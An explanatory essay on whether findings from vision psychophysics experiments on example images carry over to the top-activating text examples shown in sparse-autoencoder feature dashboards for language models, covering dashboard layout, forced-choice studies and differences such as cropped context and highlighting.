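# Do findings from vision psychophysics apply to the top-activating text examples in language-model feature dashboards?

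## What does a feature dashboard show, and what is its reader meant to learn?

A feature dashboard is a web page about one feature, a small part of a language model's internal activity. It shows the passages of text on which the feature was most active, with a few statistics and usually a short written label. Researchers read these pages to work out what each feature responds to. The usual layout comes from the AI company Anthropic, which published a dashboard for every feature extracted from a small model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

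### From neurons to features

A language model breaks text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each token, every layer of the model computes long lists of numbers, and the model uses the last list to assign probabilities to possible next tokens. One position in such a list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given token is the neuron's activation. "Unit" is a broader term for any single quantity inside a network whose value researchers can read for a given input, such as a neuron or a channel in a model that processes images.

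One way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the model and look at where the neuron's activation is high. This works poorly for many neurons because they activate highly on unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

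The leading explanation is superposition. A model benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, but any one passage involves only a few of them, so the model can store concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and a shortage of neurons may not be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss (the error that training reduces) is about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron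 with the mixed meaning.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the model's list of activations at one token, x, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, which the SAE learned in training. Each f(x) is the amount of that pattern in x, and b is a constant. The SAE's encoder computes these amounts. For each pattern, it takes a weighted sum of the entries in x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each pattern by its amount and adds the results to b. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the amounts, so nearly all the amounts are exactly zero on any given token.

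One such pattern together with its amount is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and f(x) is the feature's activation. Features are therefore units too. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model activity they reconstructed, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

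An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features have numbers but no names. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of a large public set of SAEs, explains that researchers therefore look for patterns in the texts where each feature is active. Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for something whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. On a dashboard, the word means any element the SAE learned, including those that no one can make sense of.

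### The parts of the page

Feature A/1/3450 in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied activates on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. It is a convenient first example because a program can check whether a character belongs to the Arabic script.

The most prominent part of the dashboard for feature 3450, which fires on Arabic text, is the set of top-activating examples, the passages from a dataset on which the feature's activation reached its highest values. Colour marks the activation at each token. English readers can see the format more easily in a feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its examples are short fragments that begin and end in the middle of words, and one contains "if we were going to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset". The shading runs from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest). It matters because a feature has a separate activation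 at every token. For example, Arabic letters often take up two tokens each, and feature 3450 typically fires only on the last.

Examples from lower ranges of activation appear further down and tend to be messier. When feature 3450's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens it fires on belong to Arabic script, compared with 25% when it is barely active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates, more weakly, on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

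A histogram shows how many tokens fall at each level of activation. Bricken and colleagues coloured one feature's histogram by whether the text was Arabic, and found that Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Few features can be checked this way, and the researchers point out that a similar automatic test would be hard to write for, say, text about fantasy games. A reader of an ordinary dashboard has to judge by eye whether the text fits the feature's proposed meaning.

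Dashboards often show a firing rate next to the histogram, which is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active at all. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards for many models, gives a rate of 0.138%, or about one token in 725, for a cat feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The dashboard draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, so the sample should contain about 6,500 active tokens. The top examples are a very small and unrepresentative selection of these.

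Another panel lists the next tokens that the feature makes more likely. Software multiplies the feature's pattern by the model's output weights to score every token in the vocabulary. For feature 3450, the high-scoring tokens are Arabic characters and fragments of them. For the cat feature, they are "cats", "Cats", "cat" and so on down to "feline". The list of tokens the cat feature makes less likely looks like noise, with "Aguilera" and "mainWindow" near the top. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* stresses that the calculation covers only a feature's direct effect on the output. The same post describes a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, whose role was not obvious from its dashboard. Splitting the scores for the whole vocabulary by whether a token begins with a space made it clear that the feature promotes tokens without a leading space.

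The last element is the label, which Neuronpedia puts at the top of the page. A language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the cat feature "references to cats and related terminology". According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, the labelling model is given the feature's top activations and has to explain them. Because the label is based on the top examples, it adds no independent evidence when a human reader arrives at the same answer from the same passages. Different models can also produce different labels for the same feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia shows "dense and concentrated areas or objects" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "phrases and words related to density, particularly in urban or environmental contexts" from GPT-4o mini.

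### Who reads dashboards

Anthropic's format spread quickly. *SAE-VIS*, a free software library, produces pages in the same style. When it was announced, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team and of Neuronpedia said they were already using it. By 2026, Neuronpedia let users search more than 50 million features and similar units in models from developers including Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

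Some dashboard readers want a feature they can turn up or down to steer the model's behaviour. Others are tracing how a model reached an answer and need to know what the features involved represent. Safety researchers look for features connected with deception or with backdoors in code. Templeton and colleagues found some of both, but warned against reading too much into their existence. In each case, the reader uses the dashboard to decide what a feature means, then bases further work on that interpretation.

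### Impression, prediction and causal prediction

After a minute with a dashboard, a reader has at least an impression of the feature. Five passages about the Golden Gate Bridge leave almost anyone feeling that they know what the feature is. That feeling may well be correct, but it comes just as easily when the passages share a pattern that does not hold for the feature's other activations.

Prediction is a stricter standard. It requires a reader to say whether a feature will activate on a text that was not on the dashboard, or which of two texts will activate it more. Templeton and colleagues checked one of their own readings this way. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code, so it could have been a feature for typing errors. But it did not fire on typing errors in English prose, and it did fire on code that divides by zero. They settled on the label "code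 error". A sentence about a dense loaf of bread could test the two labels for the density feature in the same way, because it fits one label better than the other.

Causal prediction means saying what will change when someone intervenes on the text or on the feature. For the text, a reader might be asked whether the activation will fall if one word is replaced. A reader might predict a feature's activation well from the general topic of a passage without knowing which word is responsible. For the feature, Bricken and colleagues set feature 3450 to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and, in one example, slightly better at predicting a full stop. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The top examples do not directly show the effects of either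 kind of intervention, so a reader has to infer them, with some help from the panel of promoted tokens.

Bricken and colleagues asked for both abilities in their criteria for a useful set of features. A reader should be able to describe when each feature is active, in a way that holds up on diverse data, and to explain its downstream effects in a way that agrees with that description. The criteria do not include how sure the reader feels. Yet when Bricken and colleagues turned to measuring interpretability, they wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. That was reasonable in 2023, when there were few alternatives, but it relies heavily on impressions.

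### Measuring what a reader can do

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long ago in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, which Gustav Fechner founded in nineteenth-century Germany. If an experimenter plays faint tones and asks after each one whether the listener heard it, a cautious listener will say yes less often than a bold one with identical hearing, so the answers reflect both hearing and caution. The standard remedy is to play the tone in one of two intervals and make the listener choose which one contained it. The experimenter then counts correct choices instead of relying on listeners' opinions of what they heard, so caution no longer affects the measurement.

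The same design works for explanations of units. Participants first see reference examples, which serve as the explanation, such as the top-activating examples from a dashboard. They then see new inputs, called query examples, and answer a question about the unit's activation on them. In a two-alternative forced choice, they pick which of two query examples activates the unit more.

In an invented text version of such a trial, the reference examples are "the tickets sold like hot cakes", "after the hike she slept like a log" and "the new puppy eats like a horse". The query examples are "the brothers finally buried the hatchet" and "the blue fabric feels like wool". A reader who thinks the feature tracks idioms will choose the hatchet sentence, while one who thinks it tracks comparisons with "like" will choose the wool sentence. Both may be equally confident after reading the reference examples,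 but the recorded activations show which choice is correct.

Guessing gives 50% correct in such a task, so a participant's score can be compared with chance. A participant with 10 right answers out of 20 has shown no sign of having learned anything from the reference examples, however clear they seemed. Guessing produces at least 15 right answers only about 2% of the time. The experimenter can also replace the reference examples with a written label, or remove them, and measure how much the score changes, a comparison that ratings of how interpretable a feature looks cannot provide.

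Researchers have run experiments of this kind on image models, and people shown example images perform well above chance. Dashboards for language models adopted the same idea, that a unit's strongest examples explain it, but people trust them mostly on the basis of impressions, and some top-activating sentences are known to mislead. It is still unclear how far the image results apply to text, where hardly anyone has run such experiments.

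## How well do example images help people predict a vision unit's activation?

Most of the evidence on example images as explanations comes from three experiments by researchers in Tübingen, Germany, published between 2020 and 2023. All three asked people to choose between two query images. In the easiest version, people who had seen a unit's top-activating photographs chose correctly 92% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the query images had slightly less extreme activations, and the photographs helped only a little when people had to say which part of an image a unit depends on.

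### Photographs against synthetic images

The first experiment used InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. It slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each place in the image. The researchers treated each grid as one unit and took the average of its numbers as the activation. They used the numbers from before the network replaces negative values with zero, so a unit's activation could be negative as well as positive.

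At the time, a popular way to explain such a unit was to generate an image by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. Nobody had measured whether the resulting pictures, called feature visualisations, help people predict what such a unit does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared these pictures with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same unit, which they had intended only as a simple baseline.

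On a typical trial, a participant saw nine reference images with very high activation on one side of the screen and nine with very low activation on the other. Two new photographs, the queries, appeared in the middle. The participant chose the query that seemed more likely to activate the unit strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beneath it, which indicated their confidence. Participants had no time limit and saw the right answer after each choice. The experimenter described the strongly activating images to participants with no background in the field as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

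The researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by activation for each unit and chose from the top and bottom of the ranking. The strong query was always among the 110 highest-ranked photographs and the weak query among the 20 lowest. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so the results do not depend on a few photographs that happened to work well.

The first round had ten participants, all familiar with networks of this kind, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 units. It varied how many reference images participants saw and whether these included weakly activating ones. The percentages of correct answers below have margins of error of two to five percentage points.

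| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image (second round) | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second round) | 91% | 72% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (first round) | 92% | 82% |

People who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, so they could not tell the answer from the queries alone. A single photograph raised the score to 73%. Adding more strongly activating images, or some weakly activating ones, tended to raise scores further, and the gain was larger for photographs than for synthetic images. Synthetic images also gave less consistent results. In the second round, which used the same layout but different units and participants with mostly different expertise, the score for synthetic images was ten points lower, while the score for photographs hardly changed.

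Neither expertise nor the choice of units made a significant difference. Critics had suspected that published visualisations look good because researchers pick the units they show. In the first round, people did slightly better on nine units picked for their clarity than on 36 random ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. With so few participants and so few hand-picked units, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of expertise or unit choice. It does show that non-specialists can use example images.

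On trials they got right, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and they chose the top confidence level much more often. Their ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations varied widely, with an average near zero on a scale from −100 to +100. Units tended to be easy when their reference images showed clear object parts or shapes, and hard when those images were very varied. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and that they could not explain how participants had done so.

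### Why 92% is an upper bound

The researchers wanted to measure the best performance that reference images could support, so they took the queries from the two ends of each unit's activation range. A person can answer such queries correctly with a rough or even mistaken idea of what activates the unit.

Suppose a unit responds to floppy ears, but a participant who sees nine spaniels concludes that it responds to dogs. If the queries are another spaniel and a lighthouse, the participant will still choose correctly. The mistake would only show up on a pair such as a spaniel and a husky, or a husky and a rabbit with drooping ears. Such pairs are rare when one query comes from the top fraction of a percent of activations and the other from the very bottom. The 92% accuracy therefore shows that people can tell a unit's extremes apart. It is an upper bound on their accuracy with more ordinary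 pairs, not a measure of how much of the unit's behaviour they understand.

Another objection to comparing the two kinds of reference image is that photographic references had an advantage because they looked more like the queries, which were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural inputs are the right test because people want to know how a network behaves on them. They add that supporters of feature visualisation saw it as a strength that the method doesn't use real photographs, because it was supposed to isolate more precisely what a unit responds to. If it did, it should also have helped people predict activations for photographs.

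The reply is convincing about which display to use, but it leaves open how participants reach their answers. They may just pick the query that looks more like the strong references, without forming any idea of what the unit responds to. Later work makes this more plausible. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar pairs of images look, and its scores correlated well with the human ones. Matching pictures therefore seems to be enough to reproduce much of the pattern in people's scores, though people may also do more than that.

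### Predicting which part of an image matters

A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur, a collar and perhaps a lawn, any of which could be activating the unit. Supporters of feature visualisation argued that synthetic images avoid this problem because they contain only what drives the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim with a task about interventions.

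The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. In one copy, the square covered the place where it lowered the unit's activation the most. In the other, it covered the place where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right choice is the copy with the lawn covered rather than the head. Because both copies come from the same photograph, general resemblance to the reference images is much less useful than in the first experiment.

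The experiment recruited 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of five conditions had 50 participants who passed the checks on attention and effort. One group saw nine synthetic reference images, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. A fourth group saw photographs that were blurred except for one patch. As with the harmful square, the researchers chose the patch where covering the image would lower the activation most. These participants knew where to look in every reference image, much as the reader of a dashboard knows which tokens a feature fired on. The last group saw no reference images.

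People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with any of the four kinds of reference image. The differences between the four kinds were not significant. Neither the synthetic images nor the blurred photographs gave people the causal insight the researchers were looking for.

People can often guess which part of a photograph matters without knowing anything about the unit, as the 60% shows. The researchers compared this with two simple rules that also ignore the unit. One rule picks the copy that leaves the main object more visible. Three of the researchers judged this by eye and filled in random answers for the roughly one third of trials where they had little confidence. The other rule picks the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Each rule gets about 63% right, so participants with good reference images did only about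 four points better than someone who assumes that networks respond to objects or to busy regions.

Photographs helped much less here than in the first experiment. They raised accuracy from 60% to about 67%, roughly a sixth of the way to a perfect score, whereas in the first experiment they raised it from about 50% to 92%, more than four fifths of the way. Lack of effort does not explain the difference. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, took it themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The team also repeated part of the first experiment on Mechanical Turk and again found that photographs helped more than synthetic images.

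The task itself may explain some of the difficulty. A square of fixed size can miss part of the area that drives the unit, and on some trials the two copies differed little in activation. Scores tended to be higher when the difference was larger. They also varied widely between units, and for one unit people were clearly worse than chance. The result is still a reason for caution about inferring causes from example images, because people who can recognise what the photographs that most strongly activate a unit have in common may be unable to say which part of a photograph causes the activation.

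### Nine networks and harder queries

InceptionV1 dates from the mid-2010s, and newer networks might be easier or harder to explain. A larger network has more units, so it might store fewer unrelated concepts in each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original forced-choice task on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Some had learned from about one million images and others from 400 million.

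The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. As before, participants saw nine strong and nine weak reference images, and the queries came from the extremes of activation. The full dataset, which includes a follow-up with harder queries, covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The main analysis uses only the 76,000 responses that passed all the quality checks.

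With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. They scored no higher on any other network than on InceptionV1 (which the paper calls GoogLeNet), and slightly lower on the most recent designs. People did not score higher on networks that classified images more accurately or made decisions more like those of humans. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every network tested with both.

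People's scores varied much more between units within a network than between networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties of units that might predict this variation. One candidate was sparseness, since a rarely active unit might respond to something specific that people can easily spot. They measured sparseness both as the average share of a unit's grid that is zero or below and as the share of images for which the whole grid is zero or below. Neither measure was strongly related to people's scores. A unit's depth in the network did not predict its score well either, except in the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, where units in later layers were easier. These results give no reason to assume that a unit is easy to understand just because it is rarely active. However, they concern ordinary channels, and sparse autoencoder features differ from those in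 more than how often they are active.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the queries less extreme while keeping the reference images the same. They took the strong queries from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of using the strongest photographs in the dataset. With photographic references, people's scores dropped steeply at the 99th percentile, even though a photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic references, people were already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test synthetic references at the 95th percentile because scores with them had been fairly low even on the extreme queries.

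Almost every unit became harder to predict with less extreme queries, but scores fell much more for some units than for others. A unit's score with extreme queries was a poor predictor of how far it would fall. A researcher therefore cannot identify the units whose top examples give a good general explanation by checking which units people find easy with extreme queries.

The harder task could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because the reference images would show the first and the queries would show the second. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting activations for 15 random units. Each plot had a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so they expected the easy and hard queries to reflect the same behaviour.

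That check is weaker than it looks, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet and the harder task used two other networks. A smooth hump can also contain several kinds of content whose activations overlap, for instance if dogs activate a unit strongly on average and wolves and foxes somewhat less. But whether or not the objection holds, someone who has seen only the top examples cannot reliably predict what the unit does on the rest of its range. Either people draw too crude a conclusion from those examples, or the unit responds moderately to something the examples do not show.

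### Right answers by elimination

The weak reference images raise another problem with these scores. If they show only corn, and one of the queries also shows corn, a participant can choose the other query without knowing what the unit responds to. Three participants in the first experiment said the weak images were important to their decisions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do by elimination. They reused trials from the 2023 experiment but replaced the nine strong reference images with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images show little or nothing of what activates the unit, so people who relied on the strong references should have dropped to 50%. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer, a newer design that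 cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, then, people could get almost a third of the way from chance to their original score without useful top examples. ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret, but the vision transformer's score is further above its own baseline, by 27 points against 23 in Colin and colleagues' calculation. People learned from the weak images what a unit does not respond to. That is real knowledge about the unit, but it means a score from this task cannot be credited to the top examples alone.

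### Prediction tasks with sparse-autoencoder features

The three Tübingen experiments tested ordinary units, many of which are probably polysemantic. Features from sparse autoencoders should be easier to predict. Colin and colleagues ran the largest human test so far of these features in vision models, using six vision transformers and 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

The researchers dropped the choice between two queries, so participants could no longer answer by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine top-activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph that marked where the feature was active. They then saw one new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. For each network, the researchers picked 559 photographs and tested the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of each one, for a total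 of 1,677 trials.

To score a click, they looked up its value on a heatmap for the new photograph and worked out what share of the pixels have values no higher than that. Call this share p, and let m be the same share for a spot of exactly average activation. The score is then:

- 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on an average spot scores 0.5 and a click on the peak scores 1, however much of the image the feature covers. For example, if an average spot ranks above 70% of the pixels and the participant's click ranks above 94%, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.9.

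The median score was 0.86 for a network trained in the traditional way, on photographs with category labels. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 for the four newer general-purpose networks, which learn from captions or unlabelled images. So people can often use top examples and heatmaps to find a feature in a new photograph. But these scores are not comparable with the forced-choice percentages, because the feature was important for the network in every new photograph, and participants never had to decide whether it was there. The heatmaps used to score participants' clicks are also estimates. When the researchers rescored the same clicks using a different heatmap method, the scores fell by 0.06 to 0.14, though the networks' ranking stayed broadly the same.

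In a companion task, participants described each feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between participants' descriptions. In the first Tübingen experiment, by contrast, photographs improved both accuracy and confidence. In the 2023 experiment, too, confident answers were more often right when people saw photographs, but for synthetic images that held for two networks at most. Confidence seems to follow accuracy only in some settings, so it cannot replace a test of accuracy.

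Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher on both tasks. The correlation with click scores was 0.91, but across only six networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how concentrated individual units' activation was within the image and found no reliable pattern of this kind. The two results may both be correct, since one compares whole networks and the other compares units, but it is too early to conclude that features active in smaller areas are easier to predict.

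Other human studies of vision features are small or measure something else. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), participants saw five top-activating images for a feature and then predicted its activation on patches of ten further images, but the study tested only two features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people without specialist knowledge rated features and neurons as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. They rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons, but they made no predictions.

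No one has yet published a large forced-choice experiment that tests people on vision features with query images that look alike. The closest study uses a language model as the participant. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, paired photographs that a vision model represents as very similar overall but that differ sharply in how much they activate a given feature. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra which photograph in each pair activates the feature more. Simple resemblance and ruling out an obviously wrong subject are much less helpful with such pairs.

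For features that the vision model DINOv3 uses on photographs of birds, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 62.8% of the time with a written description and 66.3% with the top images themselves. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0%, and then adding pictures that show how an image changes when the feature is turned up or down raised it to 74.8%. GPT-5.6-Terra scored higher with top images than with written descriptions in all eight combinations of dataset and vision model, although it had written the descriptions from those images. It never scored above 75% with top images alone. People might do better or worse, but these scores are much closer to those from the occlusion task than to 92%.

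## How does a text example differ from an example image?

In the vision experiments, participants see the whole image that the network saw, and the unit has one score for that image. A text example on a dashboard is an excerpt from a longer text, cut around a single token, and the activation at that token can depend on any earlier text, including text the excerpt omits. Reading an excerpt also takes longer than looking at an image, and most text does not activate a given feature at all. Any of these differences could change the result if someone repeated the vision experiments with text.

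### From a dataset to a snippet

To fill a dashboard, software first runs the model on many passages of equal length. For a GPT-2 small feature labeled "words related to dashboards", Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from web pages. For a feature in Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, it used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from conversations with chatbots. The top examples come only from the chosen dataset, so a feature for legal citations will look different in chat logs than in court records.

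Each passage then needs a score so that the software can rank it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that scores each text by its highest activation at any token. The vision experiments instead averaged activation over the whole image, and the two rules can produce different top lists. Suppose a feature fires at strength 4 on every word of a French paragraph and at strength 9 on a lone "merci" in an English email. The email ranks first by highest value, but the paragraph ranks first by average. A reader who sees twenty such emails may conclude that the feature is about thanking people rather than French.

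The software also crops the passages. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, which imitates Anthropic's, keeps 24 tokens around the highest activation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline in which language models write labels for features and then test them. The pipeline gave its labelling model 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature.

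These snippets do not have to come from the top of the ranking. In a 2024 blog post about an earlier version of the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI compared labels based on the strongest examples with labels based on a random sample of all the texts on which a feature fires. Labels from the random sample worked better on weak activations. But a wider sample can also hide a pattern. For one feature, the label based on the top examples was "descriptions of food or events where food is involved", with frequent mentions of leftovers. A language model using that label could tell active from inactive texts 89% of the time. The label based on a sample of the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, and accuracy dropped to 54%, close to guessing.

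Top lists can also fill up with copies. Thousands of web pages contain the sentence "the software is provided as is, without warranty of any kind". If a feature fires strongly on "warranty" in that sentence, every passage with the same preceding text gets the same activation, and one licence may fill all twenty places on the dashboard. The reader then effectively has one example, and cannot tell whether the feature responds to warranties, to legal language or to this particular licence. In an experiment, a copy among the query examples would also let participants answer by recognising it. A simple filter can remove exact copies, but it would miss the same licence with a different company name. It is unclear how often this happens on real dashboards.

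### Causes outside the snippet

Language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature can fire on a word because of text a hundred tokens earlier. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" only in texts about rivers. One of its top examples could read "when we got back to the bank there was nobody around", with a kayak trip mentioned 60 tokens earlier. A 24-token snippet would leave out the kayak trip, so a reader could think "bank" meant a financial bank. A photograph always contains whatever made the feature fire, even if participants fail to spot it.

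Paulo and colleagues report that 32-token snippets are enough to explain most features well, and that slightly longer or shorter ones made little difference to the labels' scores. They expect their pipeline to do badly on features that are active over longer contexts, and left those for later work. With longer snippets, they would have had to show the labelling model fewer of them or pay for a stronger model.

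Distant context seems to matter for a noticeable minority of features. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired in 10 million tokens when the researchers cut the text into passages of 256 tokens, but only 5% never fired when the passages were 1,024 tokens long. The simplest explanation is that some features need more preceding text than a short passage contains. Neuronpedia's dashboards for one Gemma 2 9B SAE use passages of 128 tokens, although the SAE's own context size is 1,024. A feature that needs 300 tokens of preceding text would either be missing from these dashboards or appear only through its less typical activations.

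### Highlighting shows where, not why

Some dashboards mark the active tokens with brackets or a coloured underline instead of shading. Paulo and colleagues put the marked words between double angle brackets and listed their strengths after the snippet. One of their sample snippets marks "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9. Listing the strengths raised the labels' median scores by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the positions seem to carry most of the information.

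Readers can easily mistake the position of an activation for its cause. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The feature's dashboard colours "stop" in every snippet but not the "don't" or "won't" before it, so a reader who skims the coloured words will conclude that the feature responds to "stop" in any context.

Something similar happened in Paulo and colleagues' tests with a real feature that fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because" and "this is technically correct syntax". The labelling model described the feature as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This label fits the highlighted word but also covers a large part of English prose. A language model that used the label to pick out the texts on which the feature fires scored 0.43, worse than guessing.

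The blurred photographs in the occlusion study are the closest thing in vision to text highlighting. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the sharp patches for their effect on the unit, so the patches marked a cause, or at least a region that contained one. Text highlighting only shows where the activation was high. Although their sharp patches were chosen by effect, the blurred photographs helped people no more than ordinary ones did.

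Some dashboards add information about the surrounding words. The dashboards in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) list the most common preceding tokens separately from the tokens on which the feature fires. For the "stop" feature, such a list would put "don't" and "won't" at the top, which would reveal the cause. But this works only when the cause is the word immediately before. EleutherAI searched a sample of GPT-2 features for ones that follow a small set of preceding tokens and found only a handful.

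Some features fire on the highlighted token regardless of context. EleutherAI looked for these by placing an activating token among 19 random tokens and checking whether the feature still fired. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of features passed this test. Counting highlighted words can't replace it. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the features that ranked highest in a search for signs of reasoning got more than half of their total activation from just 30 different tokens. But the "stop" feature would also look extremely concentrated by this measure, even though it depends completely on context.

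### Reading takes longer than looking

People can take in nine photographs almost at once and glance back and forth between them, but they have to read passages one after another and remember what they have read. The important words may also come at the end, so someone who reads only the first half of "the room was clean, the staff were friendly, and we will never go back" will mistake it for praise.

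Text examples take longer to inspect than images. In the occlusion experiment, participants took about four to nine seconds per trial. A text version with nine reference passages and two query passages of 32 tokens each would contain roughly 260 words, which would take more than a minute to read once at four words a second. Reading the passages for 21 such trials would take about 23 minutes, whereas the online participants who saw reference images finished a whole session of 21 trials, including instructions and practice, in six and a half minutes on average. At the same reading speed, a person would need about four minutes per feature to read the 40 snippets that Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model.

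An experimenter can respond by using fewer passages, shorter passages or fewer trials, but each has a drawback. Shorter passages leave out more of the text that caused the feature to activate, and a smaller set is more likely to share a pattern by chance. If the experimenter changes nothing, tired participants will probably start reading only the highlighted words. A low score could then reflect the effort of reading rather than a lack of information in the examples, a problem that vision researchers hardly had to consider.

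### Most texts tie at zero

Weakly activating photographs helped participants in the vision experiments. Each unit had a different value for almost every photograph, so the lowest-ranked photographs were informative. But the last step of an SAE encoder turns every negative value into zero, so a recipe for lentil soup and a list of football results both have an activation of exactly zero for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nine "minimally activating" texts would therefore be nine random texts about other things.

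An experimenter could still rank the inactive texts, and so find the lowest, by using the encoder's value before that last step. But this order would mean little for the model, since the feature adds nothing to the SAE's sum whether a text's value is −0.1 or −8.

A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens will fire 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, so a dashboard with 20 examples shows one firing in 500. That firing rate is on the high side, since most of the features Paulo and colleagues examined were active on less than 0.1% of their data.

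Now cut the 10 million tokens into 312,500 windows of 32 tokens. If the firings are independent of each other, the probability that a window contains at least one is

1 − 0.999³² ≈ 0.031

About 3% of windows activate this feature, and the other 97% are tied at zero. In the harder trials that Zimmermann and colleagues ran in 2023, the strong queries came from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. For this feature, windows at the 95th and 85th percentiles have zero activation, so participants would have to choose between two texts that don't activate it, with no right answer. A window at the 99th percentile still activates the feature, and more strongly than about two thirds of the active windows do.

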